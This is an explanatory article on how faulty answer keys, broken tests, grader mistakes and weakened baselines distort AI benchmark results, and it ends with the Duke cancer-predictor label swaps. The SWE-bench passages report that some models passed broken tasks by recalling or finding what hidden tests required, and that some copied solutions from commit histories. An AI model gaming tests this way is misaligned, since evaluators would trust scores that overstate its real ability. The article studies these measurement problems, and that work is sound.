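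Wrong answer keys lower the scores of strong models the most. Suppose 10% of a test's keys are wrong and a model never gives an answer that matches a wrong key. If its true accuracy is a, it scores 0.9 × a, so it loses more points the higher a is.

| True accuracy | Reported score | Share of reported failures that fall on wrong keys |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45.0% | 18% |
| 80% | 72.0% | 36% |
| 95% | 85.5% | 69% |
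| 99% | 89.1% | 92% |

For the model with 95% true accuracy, 14.5 of every 100 answers count as failures, and 10 of those are on questions with a wrong key. An analyst reading these failures to learn the model's weaknesses would mostly find faults in the test. The wrong keys also hide progress among the best models. A model with 99% true accuracy makes a fifth as many mistakes as one with 95%, yet their reported failure rates are 10.9% and 14.5%. No model can score above 90%, so scores level off there and progress seems to have stopped.

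Faulty questions can also change how models rank. When the Stanford AI Lab compared models on GSM8K, a test of school maths problems, DeepSeek-R1 had the third-lowest score. After the faulty questions were revised, it had the second-highest.

### FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of several hundred very hard maths problems, nearly all unpublished, which Epoch AI runs and OpenAI helped fund. Tiers 1 to 3 range from undergraduate to advanced graduate level, and Tier 4 is research mathematics. A typical problem takes a specialist several hours. The model can reason at length and run code before submitting a small program. It gets one point if the program's output matches the stored answer and zero otherwise.

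Expert mathematicians checked every FrontierMath problem before release. Epoch AI then had a random sample reviewed a second time and found errors in about 1 problem in 20. By October 2025 it knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of the problems. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, Epoch AI assumed an error rate of 10% to be cautious. It subtracted this from the 30% of problems that seemed beyond the models and concluded that about 20% of the benchmark was probably out of reach.

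The changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes two faults that affected Tier 4 scores, both fixed in January 2026. One was in the grader for one problem, so Epoch AI regraded the stored answers and found that GPT-5 Pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and three settings of GPT-5.2 had been right. The other was a mistake in another problem's wording. Epoch AI gave the corrected version to every model that had scored over 10% on the tier, and only GPT-5.2 Pro and one setting of GPT-5.2 solved it. Each of the 48 private problems was worth about 2 points, so GPT-5.2 Pro gained 4 points and most other models gained nothing. The earlier scores had therefore understated GPT-5.2 Pro's lead. In a third problem, a public example, the answer key was for a different question from the one printed, and several models had answered the printed question correctly.

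The full audit came a few months later. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI posted a notice on its page *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* saying that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems and that it believed most of the flags were valid. It promised new scores after a thorough human review. Epoch AI released version 2 on 12 June, and the changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) gives the final count.

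| | Problems in version 1 | Corrected | Removed | Problems in version 2 | Share with errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 300 | 123 | 5 | 295 | 43% |
| Tier 4 | 50 | 12 | 7 | 43 | 38% |
| All | 350 | 135 | 12 | 338 | 42% |

The final share is higher than the share first flagged, so the later work also found errors that the first pass had missed. It is also about eight times the rate that the early second reviews had suggested. Those reviews probably missed errors because human reviewers of problems this hard tend to follow the supplied solution and can overlook a mistake in it. By 2026 some models could work out many of the answers, which gave reviewers independent answers to compare with the key.

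The 42% figure also undermines the reasoning of October 2025. If that many problems were faulty, errors alone could account for the 30% that models seemed unable to solve, and there was no good evidence that any of those problems were simply too hard.

Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), which announced version 2, describes the errors as "small but critical". All scores rose, and the ranking of models stayed similar. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4.

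The most striking reported example is OpenAI's GPT-5.5, whose Tier 4 score supposedly doubled from 35% to 73%. The announcement contains neither figure. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), an article on a consultancy's website, gives the scores as about 35.4% and 72.5%. The second score comes from an unofficial leaderboard and has a margin of 7.1 points. The rise is therefore a second-hand report, but readers can use the changelog to check whether the corrections could have caused it.

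A score of 35.4% means that GPT-5.5 solved 17 of the 48 private problems. The corrections could explain nearly the whole rise, but only in the most favourable case, where all 19 faulty problems in Tier 4 were private, GPT-5.5 had failed every one of them, and it then solved all 12 that were corrected. With the other 7 removed and its other results unchanged, it would have solved 29 of 41 problems, or 71%. If it instead solved the corrected problems at the same rate as those that never had an error (17 of 29, or 59%), it would have solved about 7 of the 12, for a new score of about 59%.

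The other 14 points or so need a different explanation. Chance could explain some of them, since the model presumably took the whole test again. The corrected problems may also have been easier for models than the rest, because an AI-assisted review is most likely to catch a wrong key when the AI can find the right answer. If so, errors remain in the problems that no model could solve in early 2026, and the model's score on them is still too low.

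### Hidden tests that reject good code

Coding benchmarks use tests in place of an answer key. SWE-bench gives the model a description of an issue that an open-source project's developers have already fixed, along with the code from before the fix. The harness then runs tests that are hidden from the model. The person who wrote the original fix usually wrote these tests to check that particular change, and had no reason to allow for every other change that would also have worked.

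OpenAI knew about this problem in 2024. It had three experts review each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks and kept 500 good ones as SWE-bench Verified, whose scores became standard in announcements of new models. By early 2026, the best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures came from the models or the tasks. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's audit of the 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and another team checked any fault they reported.

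They found serious faults in 59.4% of the 138 tasks, or about 82. In 35.5% of the 138, the tests were too strict. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests import a function named get_annotation. The task description never mentions that name, so a correct solution that uses another name fails before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the description left out. One fix for a mathematics library originally resolved three issues, but the benchmark describes only one of them. Models often fixed that one correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

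Eighty-two tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. If no honest solution could pass any of them, the highest possible score was 83.6%, and the best model was already at 80.9%. (The 59.4% is not the error rate of the whole benchmark, since OpenAI picked tasks that a model had struggled with.)

Some models nevertheless passed tasks that should have been almost impossible, and OpenAI counted 31 such successes by GPT-5.2. One of these tasks has tests that require a setting called edit_only, which the task description doesn't mention. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that the web framework Django had perhaps added this setting around version 4.1, a detail it must have learned in training. Unfair tests like this favour models that have seen the answer. OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about the tasks, and all three could repeat details of some descriptions or original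 fixes word for word.

OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark in February 2026 and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a newer set with longer tasks. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation after the audit described in its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*.

The audit began with an automatic filter that flagged 286 tasks based on their instructions, tests and the models' attempts. Two separate reviews followed. In one, AI agents with access to each project's code ran the tests and investigated failed attempts. They repeated this process several times before a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In the other, five software engineers judged each flagged task before seeing the filter's analysis, and found 249 broken tasks, or 34.1%.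 OpenAI's estimate of about 30% lies between the two.

OpenAI sorts the faults into four kinds:

- Tests that insist on details the instructions never specify.
- Instructions that leave out something the tests require and that a programmer could not reasonably guess.
- Tests that check too little, so that an incomplete fix passes.
- Instructions that point toward the wrong behavior or contradict the tests.

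The third kind of fault raises scores and the others lower them, but a model can still pass a broken task. The best model passed 80.3% of the benchmark, or 587 tasks. The engineers counted only 482 sound tasks, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. For 9.4% of the benchmark, about 69 tasks, the fault the engineers chose most often was "checks too little". Even if the model passed all of those, it also passed at least 36 tasks with some other fault. It may have guessed, remembered or found what the tests required. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories.

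*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* quotes a comment from a programmer who audited the full set separately and estimated that 15% to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable. This estimate leaves out tasks that are too easy to pass, so it fits OpenAI's figure reasonably well. A second audit is useful because OpenAI was auditing a test of its own products, and a developer has much more reason to examine the tasks its model fails than those it passes. The engineers found more than twice as many tasks with weak tests as the agents did (9.4% against 4.1%), so even a careful review can undercount the faults that inflate a model's score.

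### River crossings that nobody could complete

Impossible tasks can also support claims that models are unable in principle to do something. In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*, which tested reasoning models on increasingly large versions of four puzzles. Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. Many readers took this as proof that the models do not really reason.

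In one of the puzzles, actors and their agents have to cross a river, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. For larger groups the boat held three people, which makes the puzzle impossible with six or more pairs. While there are agents on both banks, every actor has to be on the same bank as their own agent, so people can only cross as complete pairs, and the boat has room for only one pair. The first trip that takes agents across can carry at most three of them, and a pair must then bring the boat back, which leaves two agents on the far side. After that, each pair that crosses is matched by a pair that returns. The group can finish only by taking all the remaining agents over in one trip, which can carry at most three, so no more than five pairs can get across.

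The scorer ran each proposed list of moves through a simulator and gave credit only if everyone got across the river. A model that correctly answered that a puzzle was impossible therefore got the same score as one whose moves failed.

Alex Lawsen pointed this out within days in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which listed Anthropic's Claude Opus as a co-author. He later explained that he had written it as a joke and that it contained mistakes. The main one concerned another of the puzzles, the Tower of Hanoi, in which n disks take 2ⁿ − 1 moves. Lawsen argued that models failed because the answers were too long for their output limits, but he calculated the length as if it grew with the square of the number of moves, when the length of a plain list grows in proportion to it. At roughly 10 tokens per move, 10 disks need about 10,000 tokens. A limit of 64,000 tokens only matters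 from 13 disks, and the models had failed before that. Lawsen also reported that models succeeded when they could write a program to print the moves, but writing a well-known program is a different task from carrying out a thousand steps without error.

The impossible crossings do not account for all the failures on the river puzzle. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already failing with three pairs, a version that can be solved in 11 moves.

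*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, 2025) repeated the river crossing and Tower of Hanoi tests. When the river crossings were limited to ones that have a solution, models solved them for more than 100 pairs. This is less impressive than it sounds, because groups that large need a boat for at least four, and any number of pairs can then cross by repeatedly sending two pairs over and one pair back. Even so, the result means the river crossing is no longer evidence of a general collapse. On the Tower of Hanoi, models still went wrong at around eight disks, even when they could work through the moves in stages, so those results are still evidence that these models made mistakes in long procedures.

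### Correct answers that the grader rejected

Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench rose from 42% to 95%. Sayash Kapoor and colleagues at Princeton, who maintain the benchmark, published an intermediate figure that Anthropic had left out. The model scored 78% with Anthropic's Claude Code scaffold and the original grader. Correcting the grading by hand raised the score to 95%, so the scaffold accounts for about 36 of the 53 points and the grading for about 17.

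Some tasks involved randomness, so nobody could have reproduced the expected result exactly. Graders' mistakes made up a larger share of the failures as models improved, for the reason shown in the table at the start of this section. They accounted for a small part of the failures at a score of 42% and most of them at 78%, which is about when someone investigated.

Researchers at the Stanford AI Lab checked 100 GSM8K questions as graded by HELM, a public leaderboard, and found about 30 faulty. One question was ambiguous, one had a wrong answer key, and the other 28 had grading errors. For example, the grader might accept "4" but reject "$4.00".

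### Finding faulty questions from patterns of answers

Checking every question by hand is too expensive for most benchmarks. MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, has over 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. *Fantastic Bugs*, a Stanford paper presented at the NeurIPS conference in 2025, uses models' results to choose which questions an expert should look at first.

They begin with a table that has a row for each model and a column for each question, with 1 for an answer marked right and 0 for one marked wrong. Models that do well overall should usually do better on any given question too. If strong models fail a question that weak models pass, something may be wrong with it. Take six invented models that score 40, 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90 on the rest of the test:

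| Question | Results, from the weakest model to the strongest | Correlation with the rest of the test |
|---|---|---|
| Sound question | 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 1 | +0.88 |
| Key contains a popular mistake | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | −0.83 |
| Key contains an answer nobody gives | 0, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | Undefined |

The method flags the second question. Besides this correlation with the total score, it uses two measures of how strongly success on one question is associated with success on others. If the average score captures everything the questions have in common, and the models' answers are otherwise independent, none of these correlations should be negative. An expert then reviews the questions with the most negative correlations.

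Across nine benchmarks, experts confirmed faults in up to 84% of the 50 questions at the top of the list, or 42 questions. In ThaiExam, a set of Thai school and professional exams, a native speaker found that scanning software had in places misread the Thai numeral seven as a three, which made the answer key wrong.

The 84% is the best result of the nine, and it measures how many flags are right, not how many faults the method misses. On GSM8K, each of the three statistics found a good number of faults quickly and then few more, and they tended to find different ones. When every model fails a question, like the third one in the invented table, there is no variation to correlate with anything, so the method cannot distinguish a faulty question from one that is too hard. This would happen often on a benchmark like FrontierMath, where the answers are large numbers or complicated objects that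 nobody would guess by chance. A negative correlation can also come from a sound question that tests a different skill from the rest.

Language models can also help experts review questions. The Stanford researchers gave OpenAI's o1 the same 100 GSM8K questions with their answer keys and some sample answers, and 98% of the questions it flagged as faulty were faulty. This was an easy case, because the model could solve nearly all the problems and most of the faults were in formatting.

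### Letting models correct the keys that grade them

Liang Yue and Eric Vance of the University of Colorado Boulder checked whether models that all reject an answer key agree with each other. They ran 12 models, four each from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, on 5,406 MMLU questions. On 69 questions, all 12 models gave the same answer, different from the one in the answer key, according to EconoTimes' *Preprint Finds 63 Incorrect MMLU Answer Keys Among 69 Disputed Questions* (2026).

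The key was wrong in 63 of the 69 disputes, and the other 6 remain unresolved. An earlier expert review, MMLU-Redux, had already addressed 34 of these disputes, and Yue and Vance found 29 new errors. One question asks what happens to US net exports and GDP when somebody imports a Chinese-made entertainment system. According to the key, both fall. All 12 models correctly answered that net exports fall and GDP stays the same, because the purchase adds to consumption exactly what it takes from net exports.

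The models' shared answer was correct in 61 of the 63 resolved cases. In one of the remaining two, no option was fully correct, and in the other the experts chose an option that was neither the key nor the models' answer. A maintainer who replaced each key with the models' answer would have got those two wrong but still improved the test a good deal.

But MMLU is easy for these models, and *Unanimously Wrong* (2026) reports very different results for eight models on harder questions. On three sets of medical questions, all eight agreed on 55% to 59% of the questions, and 13% to 22% of those unanimous answers were wrong by the official keys. On MedXpertQA, a set written for specialists, they agreed on 29% of the questions, and 79% of those answers were wrong by the official key. Some of these "wrong" answers may be right, since the keys can contain errors too, but it would take a very large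 number of errors to explain 79%.

Models make the same mistakes because they learn from much of the same text, so agreement among twelve models is much weaker evidence than agreement among twelve independent opinions. Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, and all current models share a misconception that affects 20 of them. If the maintainer changes every answer key that all the models disagree with, 20 correct keys become wrong. Each current model then gains 2 percentage points, while a later model without the misconception loses 2 points for answering those questions correctly.

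*From Small to Large* (2026), a comparison of 12 models on medical questions, includes steps to make a model's review of the answer keys more independent. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed 612 questions without seeing any other model's answers, and had to answer each question itself before judging the key. A second reviewer, instructed to defend the published keys, then checked all 136 objections and upheld 125. Removing those 125 questions raised every model's score by two to three points and broke a tie between two DeepSeek models, but otherwise left the ranking unchanged.

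The harder questions in the same audit included 94 that no model had solved but on which at least eight of the 12 models had given the same rejected answer. Reviewers upheld the objection to the key in 59 of these cases, but the reviewer's own answer matched the models' in only 45, just under half of the 94. Replacing the key with the majority's answer would therefore have been right only about half the time. Even 45 may be too many, because the reviewers were language models and could share the other models' misconceptions.

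Asking the models again with evidence against their unanimous answer helps a little in identifying wrong answers. In *Unanimously Wrong*, the models changed between 14% and 26.5% of their wrong unanimous answers, compared with 3% to 5.5% of their right ones. A change is therefore a reason to suspect the original answer, but most of the wrong answers did not change.

Agreement also finds only some of the errors. The MMLU comparison included 85 keys that MMLU-Redux had already corrected, but all 12 models disagreed with the old key in just 34 of them, so anyone relying on unanimity would have missed the other 51. A model that has memorised a wrong key, or shares the mistake behind it, gets the point, and its answer doesn't expose the error. Reviews that start from the models' failures therefore tend to push scores up, because they restore points that the models lost unfairly without removing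 those they gained unfairly. *From Small to Large* partly guards against this by mixing in 60 random questions that all 12 models had "solved". For a maintainer with a limited budget, the safest use of agreement is to decide which questions human experts read first, and to add a random sample of the undisputed ones.

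## Inputs in the wrong order, and a weakened baseline

Wrong answer keys mostly make models look worse than they are, but a bug that weakens the baseline, the method a model is compared against, makes the model look better. This can happen even when the pipeline records all of the model's own results correctly. *SlowLab* (Ding and Feng, 2026) reports a case in which a program read greenhouse settings in the wrong order.

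### A year of experiments in four greenhouses

SlowLab tests how well AI agents run slow experiments they can't undo. An agent gets four simulated greenhouse compartments for a year. For each crop it chooses a policy of six settings: day temperature, night temperature, carbon dioxide target, hours of artificial light, and the temperature offset and humidity threshold for ventilation. A crop occupies a compartment for 180 days, so there is time for about two rounds. At the end the agent recommends one policy. A private program scores that policy by its average profit margin, in euros per square metre, across three years of weather the agent has not seen.

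Ding and Feng compared three low-cost language models (versions of DeepSeek, GLM and MiMo) with a numerical optimiser on 48 simulated sites. The optimiser fits a statistical model called a Gaussian process to the crops grown so far and uses it to choose which policies to try next. It starts from a standard grower's policy, which scores 29.34 without any experiments. The language models did not receive that policy, so the study compares general-purpose agents with a specialised tool.

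Ding and Feng also preregistered the study. Before the run, they fixed the sample size, the statistical tests and the smallest difference they would treat as important (2 euros).

### How one setting became another

Ding and Feng had tuned the Gaussian process on data that listed the settings in the same order as the task's specification. During the test, the agents received the task description with its entries in alphabetical order, and the code passed the settings on in the order it received them. The optimiser identified each setting by its position in the list, not its name.

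Suppose the specification lists the settings in the order given above, and the alphabetical list is carbon dioxide, day temperature, humidity, light, night temperature, and ventilation offset.

| Setting the program expects | Intended value | Number it receives | What that number means after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day temperature | 21 °C | 800 (carbon dioxide) | 22 °C |
| Night temperature | 17 °C | 21 (day temperature) | 17.6 °C |
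| Carbon dioxide | 800 ppm | 85 (humidity) | 1,000 ppm |
| Light | 12 hours | 12 (light) | 12 hours |
| Ventilation offset | 4 °C | 17 (night temperature) | 3.1 °C |
| Humidity threshold | 85% | 4 (ventilation offset) | 80% |

A person would notice a day temperature of 800 °C, but a program accepts any six numbers. Programs of this kind also often rescale each setting first, so that 0 stands for its lowest allowed value and 1 for its highest. SlowLab allows carbon dioxide levels from 400 to 1,200 ppm, so 800 becomes 0.5. In the first position, 0.5 means a day temperature of 22 °C, halfway between the limits of 18 and 26 °C. The last column shows the whole policy misread in this way. It is an ordinary greenhouse policy, so someone who printed the program's inputs might see nothing wrong.

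The optimiser got worse but did not fail. A Gaussian process predicts a policy's margin from the results of similar policies, and tuning typically determines how much weight a difference in each setting gets. The mix-up affected every policy in the same way, so similar policies still looked fairly similar, but the weights applied to the wrong settings. In the example, a difference in humidity would count as a difference in carbon dioxide. On development data, the optimiser's accuracy at ranking crops across seasons fell from 0.81 to 0.69. The fault also affected a tool that predicts a growing crop's final margin, raising its error at day 90 from 5.8 to 12.6 euros. The language models could use this tool too.

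Ding and Feng had validated both before the run, but only through the offline path, which works on stored data and kept the settings in their original order. The alphabetical order appeared only in live sessions. Programmers often sort entries this way so that the same content always produces the same hash, a short fingerprint of a file or message. Ding and Feng used hashes to audit every message in the study.

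The fault was not visible in the scores either. The faulty optimiser still beat the grower's policy by 1.76 euros and outscored all three language models, as one would expect of a specialised tool.

### What changed after the correction

The table shows each language model's score minus the optimiser's, in euros per square metre, with 95% intervals and p-values adjusted for multiple tests.

| Model | Original result | Corrected result |
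|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | −3.09 (−4.35 to −1.80), p < 0.001 | −5.60 (−6.91 to −4.00), p < 0.001 |
| GLM | −1.43 (−2.93 to −0.03), p = 0.29 | −3.99 (−5.34 to −2.41), p < 0.001 |
| MiMo | −2.05 (−3.57 to −0.72), p = 0.044 | −4.71 (−6.39 to −3.23), p < 0.001 |

A reader could have concluded from the original GLM result that a cheap general-purpose model does about as well as an optimiser built for the task. After the correction, all three models did significantly worse than the optimiser, by more than 2 euros even at the most favourable end of each interval.

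The language models' scores hardly changed. Only 26 of their runs had received a prediction from the faulty tool, 16 of them GLM's. The optimiser's mean score rose by 2.52 euros, from 31.10 to 33.62, and the three gaps widened by 2.51, 2.56 and 2.66 euros. A reviewer who read the language models' transcripts and checked their scores would have found almost nothing to correct.

The fault had also affected how Ding and Feng tuned the optimiser. At first the optimiser searches only within a set distance of the best policy it has tried. They chose this distance from three candidates, using a rule fixed in advance and the candidates' scores on development sites. For day temperature, 15% of the allowed range is 1.2 °C and 35% is 2.8 °C.

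| Initial search distance | Score with the error | Score after the fix |
|---|---|---|
| 15% of each range | 38.83 | 36.38 |
| 25% | 37.45 | 37.79 |
| 35% | 35.57 | 38.13 |

With the error, the rule selected a distance of 15%, perhaps because an optimiser that predicts badly does less harm if it stays close to a good starting point. After the fix, it selected 35%. If Ding and Feng had corrected the order but kept the old distance, the optimiser would still have searched too narrowly. The development scores could not have revealed the bug, because the best score was higher with the error than without it. Since 35% was the widest candidate, a wider search might improve the optimiser further.

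One of the study's secondary findings disappeared after the correction. Ding and Feng had tested whether the language models interpret evidence badly by giving them the records of finished campaigns and asking each for a recommendation. In the original analysis, all three models did significantly worse than the methods that had collected the records, especially on the optimiser's records. Two of these losses were 1.48 and 1.22 euros. In the corrected analysis, the losses were between 0.40 and 0.64 euros, and none was significant. Developers relying on the original result would have worked on how models read results, but the corrected result suggests that the problem is where the models start and what they try.

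MiMo's improvement over the recommendation it made before any experiments was also no longer statistically significant, falling from 2.19 euros (p = 0.031) to 2.05 euros (p = 0.064).

One test lost significance even though its data barely changed. DeepSeek scored 1.33 euros below the grower's policy in the original analysis and 1.32 below it in the corrected one, but the p-value rose from 0.045 to 0.064. The secondary tests used the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which multiplies each p-value by the number of tests (17 here) divided by its rank, counting from the smallest. The figures are consistent with this p-value moving from seventh smallest to fifth smallest, which raises the multiplier from 17/7 to 17/5. The bug in the optimiser could therefore change the result of a comparison that did not involve it.

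### What the locks did and did not protect

The run could start only if the hashes of 167 files matched those recorded beforehand. This check guarantees that the code is what the researchers registered, but not that it is correct, so the bug remained. Ding and Feng also repeated 12 campaigns on another machine and got identical results, but this could not have revealed the bug, because replays reproduce bugs too.

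Ding and Feng had already seen the original results when they rebuilt the baseline, and researchers in that position could keep adjusting it until they liked the answer. The preregistration left them little room to do so because it had already fixed the rule for choosing the search distance. They reran all 192 optimiser campaigns with the same sites, weather years and random seeds, then ran the analysis code once on the corrected data. They had locked that code before any scores existed. For the 26 affected language-model runs, they replayed the recorded conversation up to the first faulty prediction, checked every outgoing message byte for byte, and let the model continue from there. They published the original results next to the corrected ones.

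Some doubt remains about those 26 runs, because they resumed days after they started and the companies could have changed their models in between. The size of the gap also depends on the simulation. On 16 sites with more heat exchange through the side walls, DeepSeek trailed the optimiser by only 2.19 euros and MiMo finished 0.30 euros ahead.

The repaired code finds each setting by name and puts it in the position the optimiser requires. A new test compares the deployed path, which the live sessions use, with the offline one. A programmer can run such a test by sending one policy down both paths and requiring the same prediction. The policy's values must differ from one another after rescaling, because six values of 0.5 are the same in any order. The test would miss an error that both paths share, because it checks only whether they agree.

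### The preferred answer always came first

Besides the leakage between paired examples, Kirin found an ordering error in earlier work on looped language models. A scorer compared two candidate answers and picked the better one. In training the candidates came in random order, but in testing the preferred candidate always came first. The scorer had learned to favour the first candidate, and this bias inflated its test score.

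A constant term can bias a linear scorer toward the first candidate. Suppose the scorer computes w·(h₁ − h₂) + b, where h₁ and h₂ are the activations for the first and second candidates, and picks the first if the result is positive. Let b be 0.5, and take a pair in which w·h is 0.2 higher for the worse answer. With the better answer first, the result is −0.2 + 0.5 = 0.3, so the scorer picks correctly. With the order reversed, the result is 0.2 + 0.5 = 0.7, so it picks the first candidate again and is wrong. A test that always puts the better answer first would record only the correct choice.

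A scorer with no skill that picks the first candidate 70% of the time would get 70% on a test that always puts the correct candidate first. If it judged every pair in both orders, it would get 70% in one and 30% in the other, for an average of 50%. Kirin now scores both orders. The current ranking probe also has no constant term, so swapping the candidates reverses the sign of its score and its choice doesn't depend on their order. A dummy program that always picks the first candidate would have scored 100% on the old test, exposing the flaw. Reversed class labels invert a score instead of inflating it.

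### Starting models that scored too low

Studies of training methods usually report how much a model's score improves after training, so an understated starting score makes the training look more effective. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers on reinforcement learning for reasoning. They wrote that the true improvement was unclear in most of them, because the papers reported much lower scores for the starting models than official releases or standardised evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the trained model scored below the properly evaluated starting model. Likely causes of the low starting scores included unsuitable answer formats, failures to extract the answer from a reply, and limits on reply length.

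One of the seven was by Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*. This kind of training normally rewards a model when a program confirms that its final answer is correct. Shao and colleagues gave rewards at random instead, and the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B still gained 21.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 maths problems. It gained 29.1 points when they rewarded correct answers. Both gains start from a score of 49.4%, but the critics' figure for the untrained model is 64.3%, according to a Graphcore research note also titled *Spurious Rewards*. Measured from 64.3%, the gains would be 6.5 and 14.2 points.

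That subtraction mixes two ways of testing. A better test set-up might have raised the trained model's score too, leaving the gain intact. Chandak and colleagues could not rule this out because they compared published figures and did not retest the trained models. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (Stoltz, Taylor and Kumar, 2026) overstates the critique by describing it as an attempted replication that failed to find improvements. It also cites McGreivy and Hakim's 2024 review of 76 papers that claim machine learning solves partial differential equations faster than numerical methods. Of those papers, 60 under-reported the numerical baselines.

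An appendix to *Spurious Rewards* helps settle the question by giving the untrained model's scores with five different prompts. The last column below assumes that unreadable answers count as wrong.

| Prompt | Accuracy before training | Replies with a readable answer | Correct among readable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen's default | 49.4% | 78.9% | 63% |
| The label "Math Problem:" | 55.8% | 72.1% | 77% |
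| From the SimpleRL-Zoo project | 63.2% | 85.4% | 74% |
| From the standardised evaluation | 61.6% | 93.1% | 66% |
| Meaningless Latin placeholder text | 68.8% | 84.1% | 82% |

The placeholder text alone added 19.4 points, nearly as much as training with random rewards did. After training, accuracy was similar with the first three prompts. If they all ended near the 78.5% that correct rewards produced with the default prompt, the gain would be about 29, 23 or 15 points, depending on the prompt. A better prompt helps the untrained model much more than the trained one, so a good part of the reported gain came from the untrained model's low starting accuracy.

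In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, Shao and colleagues acknowledge that papers can report different baselines because they use different prompts, but say that their results hold across several prompts. Their baseline was also defensible, since they used the model developer's default prompt. In the revised *Spurious Rewards* abstract of February 2026, they still report both gains, but now write that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen models "that do not reflect genuine capability improvements", which is close to the critics' view.

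In another of the seven papers, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) reported that training on a single maths problem raised a smaller Qwen model from 36.0% to 73.6% on the same test. To check how much of this came from learning the answer format, they rewarded the model for any readable answer, right or wrong, and accuracy still reached 65.0%. In the abstract of the NeurIPS version, they count only 8.6 of the 37.6 points as improvement beyond format correction. They also found that giving the 7B model a different problem from their training set as an example in the prompt raised accuracy from 51.0% to 75.4% without any training. Training on that problem raised it to 79.2%.

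Before training, the smaller model was failing to reach the right answers with that prompt, so a more lenient scorer would not have repaired the baseline. Only about 60% of its replies put the answer in the required box, but when Wang and colleagues had a second language model look for the correct answer anywhere in each reply, accuracy was 35.8%, almost the same as with the original scorer.

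## Reversed labels and flipped signs, from cancer predictors to language models

The greenhouse optimiser did somewhat worse because its six settings arrived in the wrong order. Swapping two labels can reverse a finding. In the best-known example, researchers at Duke University published models, starting in 2006, that were supposed to use the activity of a tumour's genes to predict which chemotherapy drug would work. For some drugs, they had swapped the labels "sensitive" and "resistant". An accurate model trained on swapped labels would recommend a drug to the patients it could not help.

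### How the Duke predictors went wrong

Anil Potti, Joseph Nevins and colleagues used the NCI60, a panel of cancer cell lines with public data on gene activity and response to chemotherapy drugs. For each drug, they picked the most sensitive and most resistant lines, found the genes whose activity differed most between the two groups, and trained a model on those genes to classify patients. They reported success with seven drugs. By August 2009, other papers had cited the work 212 times.

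Keith Baggerly and Kevin Coombes, statisticians at the MD Anderson Cancer Center, investigated the method because colleagues wanted to use it. They describe their findings in *Deriving chemosensitivity from cell lines* (Baggerly and Coombes, 2009). An early clue was a mismatch in the data used to test the Duke paper's model for the drug doxorubicin. Of the 122 leukaemia patients, the paper listed 23 as sensitive and 99 as resistant, but the study it cited as the source of the data had 94 sensitive and 28 resistant.

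A second error shifted the gene names by one row. For the drug cisplatin, for example, the software selected the measurements in row 98 of a table, but the published list gave the gene name from row 97. The listed genes did not clearly differ between sensitive and resistant cell lines, while the genes one row down separated them cleanly. A shift like this can happen when one program counts the heading as a row and another doesn't.

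The shift need not affect the predictions, because the model uses the measurements and not the gene names. But it ruins any biological explanation based on those names. The Duke researchers had pointed to DNA repair genes such as ERCC1 and ERCC4 as a sign that their cisplatin model made sense. After undoing the shift, Baggerly and Coombes could reproduce 41 of the 45 entries on the list. The other four were the DNA repair entries the paper had singled out, and the study's equipment had not measured two of them.

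### Working backwards from the published data

The Duke files often left out the names of the cell lines, so Baggerly and Coombes had to infer them. The doxorubicin file had 8,958 unnamed rows. Baggerly and Coombes worked out how the Duke team had rescaled the numbers, did the same to the public NCI60 data, and compared rows until all 8,958 matched. They could then identify the cell line in each column. One of the lines labelled "sensitive" was NCI/ADR-RES, which is named for its resistance to adriamycin, another name for doxorubicin.

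For cisplatin, they guessed which cell lines belonged to each group and ran the Duke software. They then counted how many of the genes it selected were on the published list, after allowing for the shift. Their first guess produced 30 matches. They then switched the group of one cell line at a time and kept the best change, which raised the count to 36 and then 41. The software then also reproduced the published chart of gene activity exactly.

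The same search identified the cell lines for a third drug, pemetrexed. The gene names were again off by one row, and the public dose measurements showed that the two labels were reversed. The software gave no warning because it received the groups as 0 and 1, and it can find genes that separate two groups without information about which group is which.

Baggerly and Coombes then compared twelve sources of information on the Duke models and found at least one reversal for every drug they could check more than once. For paclitaxel and doxorubicin, the labels were reversed in the 2006 paper's charts but correct in a 2008 paper's charts, yet both papers reported better-than-chance predictions for patients. If the charts show how the models were trained, at least one of the two reported results for each drug must be false.

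### What became of the trials and papers

Potti and Nevins replied in 2007 that their approach was "reproducible and robust" and that the leukaemia labels were accurate. They admitted some errors in the posted files but said nearly all of them were clerical and did not affect the tests. A later correction acknowledged duplicate samples, but the replacement file still had duplicates and listed six patients as both sensitive and resistant.

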